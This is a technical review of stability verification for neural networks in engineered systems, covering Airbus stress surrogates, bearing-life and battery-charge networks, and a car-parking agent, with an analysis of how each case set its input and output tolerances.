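A counterexample shows that the network violates the condition, but the network's answer may still be reasonable. A perturbed 0 can look enough like a 6 that a person would accept either label. Afzal, Gupta and colleagues, in *False Positives in Robustness Checking of Neural Networks*, measured how often this happens. In place of a human expert, they used a group of other classifiers and accepted any label that about 30% of the group gave.

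By this standard, 6.9% of the counterexamples for one handwritten-digit network and 1.95% of those for one CIFAR-10 network were false positives. (The paper presents these as results for the whole benchmarks, but its counts for all the networks give 5.7% and 3.4%.) The researchers then checked the counterexamples for the same two networks by hand. They judged 79 of the 695 for the digit network to be false positives, which is 11.4%, although the paper gives 12.86%. For the CIFAR-10 network, they judged 5.7% to be false positives.

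They also changed the property so that the network could give any label the group accepted for the original image. In a second check by hand, the share of false positives for the digit network fell to 3.2%. But the verifier proved only 307 of about 1,000 images stable, up from 294. Most images with a doubtful counterexample evidently had a genuine one as well, so false positives explain little of this network's instability.

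In regression, too, a counterexample can reflect correct behaviour. For instance, the cliff in the example network is correct if a real valve opens there. To find out whether a counterexample reveals a fault in the network, the engineer has to compare the outputs with the reference function.

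## Case studies from aircraft maintenance and other engineered systems

Most published stability tests concern classifiers, but engineered systems more often need a network that outputs a physical quantity, such as a stress, a remaining lifetime or a battery's charge. For these networks, the engineer has to set an output tolerance as well as an input radius, and the methods for choosing them vary widely across the few published cases.

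### Aircraft stresses at Airbus

Maintenance planners often assume that every aircraft in a fleet has had a similar flight history, and they plan for the worst case. To tailor maintenance to one aircraft, they would need to know the stresses that its flights put on each part. Engineers normally compute these stresses with finite-element simulations, which take too long to run on a full flight history. In *Surrogate Neural Networks Local Stability for Aircraft Predictive Maintenance*, Ducoffe, Povéda and colleagues (2024) tested neural networks that replace the simulation. Each network predicts 81 stresses from 216 loads and has two hidden layers of 165 ReLU units. The networks were research prototypes, less mature than the models Airbus was then developing, so the results do not describe a system in service.

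Each load may vary by up to 5% of its own value. The tolerance for each output i depends on the size of the prediction:

|fᵢ(x′) − fᵢ(x)| ≤ 1 if |fᵢ(x)| ≤ 10,

|fᵢ(x′) − fᵢ(x)| ≤ 0.05·|fᵢ(x)| otherwise.

The researchers call this the "bow tie" because the permitted region is a band of constant width for small stresses, with a wedge on either side that widens as the stress grows. A test point passes only if all 81 outputs stay within their tolerances.

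The values reflect safety requirements based on the expertise of aircraft structure specialists who were helping to develop the maintenance system. The paper does not derive them from measured load errors or from the effect of a stress error on maintenance. According to the paper, the 5% for outputs was chosen to match the 5% for inputs, and specialists can refine the values later.

Airbus had previously checked stability by sampling random perturbations around each test point. With 216 inputs, sampling is unlikely to come near the worst case, for the reasons given in the previous section.

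The new procedure starts with a gradient attack. It then uses linear bounds to try to prove stability at the points where the attack failed, and a complete mixed-integer solver for any points still undecided. The group applied it to 1,000 test points with the same distribution as the training data. The table gives the results for two networks, one trained for 2 epochs (passes through the training data) and one for 500.

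| | 2 epochs | 500 epochs |
|---|---|---|
| Refuted by the attack | 442 | 448 |
| Proved by linear bounds | 554 | 529 |
| Proved by the complete solver | 4 | 23 |
| Time for all three steps | 16.6 s | 320 s |
| Time for attack and complete solver | 19.8 s | 580 s |
| Time for linear bounds and complete solver | 267 s | 827 s |
| Time for complete solver alone | 267 s | 1,091 s |

The attack found every unstable point, since the complete solver on its own refuted the same numbers of points. Running the attack first saves a lot of time, because the solver takes far longer to find the hundreds of counterexamples itself. For the 500-epoch network, the last 23 points took 307 of the 320 seconds, so a few additional difficult points could raise the total considerably.

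Longer training did not make the network more stable. The failure rates, 44.2% and 44.8%, differ by less than the margin of error, which is about three percentage points for a sample of 1,000 points. Longer training did make stability harder to prove, because the linear bounds left more points undecided.

A test point fails if even one of its 81 predicted stresses is unstable, so a 44% failure rate for test points does not mean that 44% of the predicted stresses are unstable. If outputs failed independently, a failure rate of only 0.7% per output would produce the same result. In practice, some outputs were much easier to attack than others.

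The proofs also cover only the neighbourhoods of the 1,000 points, as the researchers acknowledge. The covering argument from the section on formal proofs would not help, because dividing each input's range into just two cells would require 2²¹⁶ proofs, or about 10⁶⁵.

### Examining the bow tie

The tolerance drops from 1 at an output of 10 to about 0.5 just above it, and does not return to 1 until the output reaches 20. As a result, the same pair of inputs can pass or fail depending on which of them is the test point. Suppose the outputs are 9.8 and 10.5, and each input lies within the other's permitted range. The change of 0.7 is within the tolerance of 1 at 9.8 but exceeds the tolerance of 0.525 at 10.5.

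A tolerance of "1 or 5%, whichever is larger" would remove the jump. Ducoffe and colleagues found most counterexamples at outputs above 10, but they do not report how many lay between 10 and 20, where this change would matter.

Using the same percentage for inputs and outputs also causes a problem when loads cancel. Suppose a model computes x₁ − x₂, and this is exactly the true relation. At loads of 100 and 80 the output is 20, so a 5% tolerance is 1. Raising the first load by 5% and lowering the second by 5% gives 105 − 76 = 29, so the model fails with a change of 9, nine times the tolerance, even though it is perfectly accurate. A network that passed could change by at most 1, so it would have to be wrong by at least 4 at one of the two inputs.

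The same happens in any model that adds up contributions c₁, …, cₙ, each proportional to one load. The worst change and the tolerance for outputs above 10 are

0.05·(|c₁| + … + |cₙ|) and 0.05·|c₁ + … + cₙ|.

These are equal only if no two contributions have opposite signs. Otherwise the worst change is larger, so the model fails whenever one load relieves the stress that another causes. This is common in aircraft. For example, the weight of a wing and its fuel offsets part of the bending that lift produces.

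This example illustrates the thresholds. It is not the study's explanation of its counterexamples, and it only partly fits the reported results. Opposing loads of 100 and 95 would give an output of 5 and a worst change of 9.75, so strong cancellation should also cause failures at outputs below 10, but the study found almost none there. Mild cancellation fits the results better. Contributions of 13 and −1 give an output of 12, which can change by 0.7, more than the tolerance of 0.6. Contributions of 9 and −1 give an output of 8, which can change by only 0.5, well within the tolerance of 1.

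Running the original simulation at the counterexamples would show whether the tolerance or the network is at fault there.

The 5% rule makes more sense if the load errors share a cause. Suppose a calibration error raises every load by 5%. The two loads in the example become 105 and 84, and the output rises from 20 to 21, the most the tolerance allows. But the bow tie condition allows the errors in all 216 loads to be independent and to combine in the worst way. Separate limits for shared and individual errors, like those in the section on operational noise, would describe the load errors better.

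The meaning of 5% also depends on how the network's inputs and outputs are normalised, which the paper does not specify. If the normalisation only divides by a constant, 5% of the normalised load is 5% of the physical load. If it also subtracts the average, a load equal to the average becomes zero, and a 5% bound allows it no variation.

Ducoffe and colleagues conclude that further work should investigate whether looser constraints are feasible. That seems right, but a high failure rate does not by itself justify loosening a tolerance, which must still be tight enough for sound maintenance decisions. Fatigue damage typically grows as a power of stress. If the power is 5, overestimating stress by 5% raises the estimated damage by about 28%, and overestimating it by 10% raises the estimate by about 61%. A structures engineer could set the stress tolerance by working back from the largest damage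 error the inspection schedule can accommodate.

### Later attempts to train for stability

In slides from November 2024, Ducoffe again reported that about 45% of test points were unstable and described about 40% of the outputs as problematic. The slides list three ways to train more stable networks: data augmentation, certified training, and constraining the weights to limit the Lipschitz constant. They give results only for the first two.

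Data augmentation adds perturbed inputs to the training data, and each one needs a target output. The Airbus team considered using either the true stress for the original loads or the network's own prediction, clipped to the bow tie. Both choices are reasonable if the perturbation is a measurement error, but the loads may also have really changed. In the cancellation example, loads of 105 and 76 produce a stress of 29, whereas the training target would be 20 under the first choice and at most 21 under the second. Training on either target would then make the network more stable but less accurate.

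Certified training computes guaranteed output bounds during training and penalises the network when they extend beyond the tolerance. The team used it to train a separate network for each of five problematic outputs. Attacks succeeded 5% to 10% less often than on the earlier models. This gain is small compared with the original failure rate, though Ducoffe calls the results promising. The slides do not report results for a network with all 81 outputs.

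### Remaining life of bearings

ForMuLA, a joint project on formal methods by Collins Aerospace and EASA, studied a convolutional network that estimates the remaining useful life of mechanical bearings in airborne equipment. Maintenance staff on the ground use the estimate. *IPC Project ForMuLA*, EASA's summary of the 2023 report, reports that the project showed formal methods can provide evidence of stability, robustness and intended behaviour for several of the agency's objectives, and names scalability as the main remaining challenge.

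The engineers wanted global properties, which hold over the whole input domain. In *Formal Verification of a Neural Network Based Prognostics System for Aircraft Equipment*, Kirov, Rollini and colleagues (2024) replaced each global property with local ones at the points of the test set. They combined a method that computes guaranteed output bounds with a search for counterexamples by simulation, much as Airbus did. They left to future work how closely the local properties approximate the global one, so passing at every test point does not establish global stability.

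The seriousness of this gap depends partly on how stability is defined. *Next Steps for Trustworthy Machine Learning* (Cofer, 2023), a Collins Aerospace presentation, defines it as the response to perturbations around training points and treats inputs between those points as a matter of generalization. Under that definition, local checks are the natural evidence of stability. EASA's objective LM-12 asks for stability across the whole operational design domain, so an applicant would still have to account for inputs between the training points.

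Cofer expected networks with a few well-defined sensor inputs to be the first to meet strict assurance requirements. The bearing networks are harder to assure because each reads several measurements over a window of time, which gives it 400 to 800 inputs.

Kirov and Rollini (2024), in *Benchmark*, turned the bearing problem into a public test for verifiers. It has three networks, with between 5,500 and 28,000 units according to *The Third International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2022)* (2022), and three kinds of property:

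| Property | Input change | Requirement |
|---|---|---|
| Robustness | 5% to 40%, in 2 to 16 inputs | estimate stays within set limits |
| Monotonicity | shifts of 5% to 20% | estimate moves in the expected direction |
| If-then | any input in given ranges | estimate lies in an expected range |

Stability, monotonicity and if-then properties catch different errors. A network that always predicts 500 hours of remaining life is perfectly stable and passes a monotonicity check that only forbids the estimate from rising as a bearing wears. An if-then property can reject this network by requiring a short remaining life when the measurements indicate severe wear. Monotonicity catches errors that stability permits, such as a small rise in estimated life when the bearing's condition gets worse.

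In *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)*, seven tools solved all 62 problems, proving 45 properties and refuting 17. The total combines all three kinds of property, so the 27% refuted is not the failure rate of the stability checks. The results also show why combining methods helps. CORA proved all 45 true properties but found none of the counterexamples, while SobolBox found all 17 counterexamples but proved only one property.

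The verifiers can now handle networks of this size, so the scaling problem that EASA described in 2023 has become less severe. But the competition's robustness problems perturb at most 16 inputs, or 4% of the smallest network's inputs, while noise in a real sensor affects every reading in the time window. The results therefore provide little evidence of how well the verifiers would handle the same networks under a realistic noise model.

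### Battery charge and engine life

Pal, Manzanas Lopez and Johnson (2023) perturb whole time windows in *Robustness Verification of Deep Neural Networks using Star-Based Reachability Analysis*. They state the delta-epsilon condition in its usual form and apply it to two networks that read sensor data over 30 time steps. One estimates the charge of a lithium-ion battery, and the other estimates the remaining life of a simulated turbofan engine.

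For the battery, they set the noise to between 1% and 10% of the mean signal and required the estimate to stay within 5% of the actual charge. They computed guaranteed output ranges for 100 consecutive windows. The method is incomplete, so a failed proof does not mean that a counterexample exists.

| Noise, relative to the mean | One of five features noisy | All five features noisy |
|---|---|---|
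| 1% | 100% proved | 100% proved |
| 2.5% | 100% proved | 0% proved |
| 5% | 100% proved | 0% proved |

The computed ranges widened gradually, despite the abrupt drop from 100% to 0%. At 2.5% noise, on average 74% of each range still lay within the limits, and at 5% noise 36% did. Both figures fit a range that widens in proportion to the noise and reaches the limits at about 1.8% noise. All the windows probably failed together because consecutive windows from one battery are so similar. This similarity also makes them much weaker evidence than 100 independent tests would be.

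The results were the same whether the noise affected all 30 time steps or only the last one. Pal and colleagues suggest that the last reading has the most influence on the estimate. If so, improving the accuracy of that reading would help more than filtering the older ones. When one feature was noisy, the proofs took about 21 seconds per window with noise at every step, compared with 0.7 seconds with noise at only the last step.

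For the engine, the estimate had to be within 10 operating cycles of the actual remaining life. With noise in the last reading of one sensor, the method proved this for only 13 of 100 windows, and the number did not change with the noise level. (The paper's text gives the levels as 0.1%, 0.5% and 1%, but its table lists 1%, 2.5% and 5%.)

The cause is almost certainly poor accuracy, not instability. On average, 13% of each computed range lay within the limits. The 13 successful windows account for all of this overlap, so in the other 87 the range lay entirely outside the limits. Because each range includes the network's estimate for the noise-free input, the network must have been wrong by more than 10 cycles in those 87 windows even without noise.

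This happened because Pal and colleagues centred the limits on the actual value. Their 10-cycle limit applies to total error (R in the section on output tolerances) and is not a value of ε. When the network's own error exceeds R, no ε can meet the requirement. Centring the limits on the network's noise-free estimate would have tested stability, and a separate comparison with the actual values would have shown the poor accuracy.

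### Automated parking

In *Robustness Verification of a Reinforcement Learning-based Agent for Automated Car Parking*, Bellotti, Berta and colleagues from the University of Genoa and Audi tested a network that parks a simulated car, using limits that do not depend on the original output. They defined dangerous combinations of commands for three situations with a risk of collision. With parked cars on both sides, for example, the network must not combine at least 90% throttle with a sharp turn. The researchers chose the situations and set the command limits by trial and error in the simulator.

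The network gave none of the dangerous commands on clean inputs. Increasing levels of noise were then added to its lidar (laser distance) readings, with 1,000 trials at each level. In one test, the network gave a dangerous command in 11% of trials. At higher noise levels, dangerous commands became less common in most tests because the network often kept the car stationary.

Under a delta-epsilon condition, switching from a moderate throttle to a standstill would probably count as a violation because the output changes so much, even though stopping is the safer response to unreliable readings. For a controller with a safe default action, limits on dangerous outputs can therefore be more useful than a limit on how much the output changes.

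The researchers used the formal verifier Marabou, but they list verifying input ranges as future work. Each query therefore appears to check a single noisy input, which would give the same information as running the network once. The noise results are best read as a statistical test, not as proofs that cover every perturbation of a given size.

### How the cases justified their thresholds

| Case | Basis for the input change | Basis for the output limit |
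|---|---|---|
| Airbus stresses | expert judgement, 5% of each load | expert judgement, matched to the input percentage |
| Bearing benchmark | range of values for testing verifiers | set separately for each problem |
| Battery charge | series of trial noise levels | fixed band around the actual charge |
| Engine life | series of trial noise levels | fixed band around the actual life |
| Automated parking | noise raised step by step | trials in a simulator |

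None of these cases derives its input radius from an error budget for the sensors. The fuel-injection study described earlier came closer by using noise from real measurements. The car-following study is the best example of how to set the output threshold, because it computed the permitted error from the controller and the car's dynamics. Trial values are still useful for finding how much noise a network can withstand, but an engineer then has to compare that amount with the actual noise.

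A maintenance network could use the same approach as the car-following study. Suppose an airline inspects a bearing every 50 hours and replaces it if its estimated remaining life is 100 hours or less. A bearing with an estimate just above 100 hours stays in use until the next inspection, so the estimate can be up to 50 hours too high without the bearing failing before then. If the network's own error is at most 30 hours, that leaves 20 hours for error caused by noise.

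The limit can be much looser for a newer bearing. If the estimate is 1,000 hours, the true life could be 900 hours lower and the next 50 hours would still be safe. A single tolerance of 20 hours would reject networks for errors that do not affect any decision, while a tolerance based on the average bearing could be too loose near the replacement threshold. The tolerance should therefore tighten as the estimate approaches 100 hours, and the airline's inspection schedule determines by how much.
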